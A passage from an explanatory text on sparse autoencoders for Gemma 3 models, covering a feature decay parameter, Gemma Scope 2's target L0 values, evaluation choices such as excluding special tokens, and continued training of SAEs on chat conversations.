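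where $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ and training sets $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1. A value near 1 makes the state fade slowly. The slowest 1% of features kept a clearer signal of the injection at long distances, though they were less accurate than standard features at the passage itself.

### What the documentation of public SAEs covers

*Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) includes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The documentation lists target L0 values of 10, 50, 100 or 150, depending on the SAE. These targets are for text like Gemma 3's pre-training data, and the developers also evaluated the SAEs on such text unless they note otherwise.

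The standard test uses 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excludes special tokens, such as the markers that open and close a text. Excluding them makes averages cleaner but removes some of the tokens on which a frozen threshold is most likely to fail. In chat models, the markers that introduce the user's turn appear in every conversation and can have much longer activation vectors than ordinary words.

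For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the base-model SAEs and trained them further on conversations, using prompts from two public collections and replies from the corresponding Gemma model. They report that starting from the base-model SAEs speeds up training and stabilises the calibration of sparsity. The documentation gives no separate L0 for code, other languages or long conversations, so someone who applies an SAE labelled "L0 50" to Finnish chats has to measure the actual L0 and reconstruction error on them.
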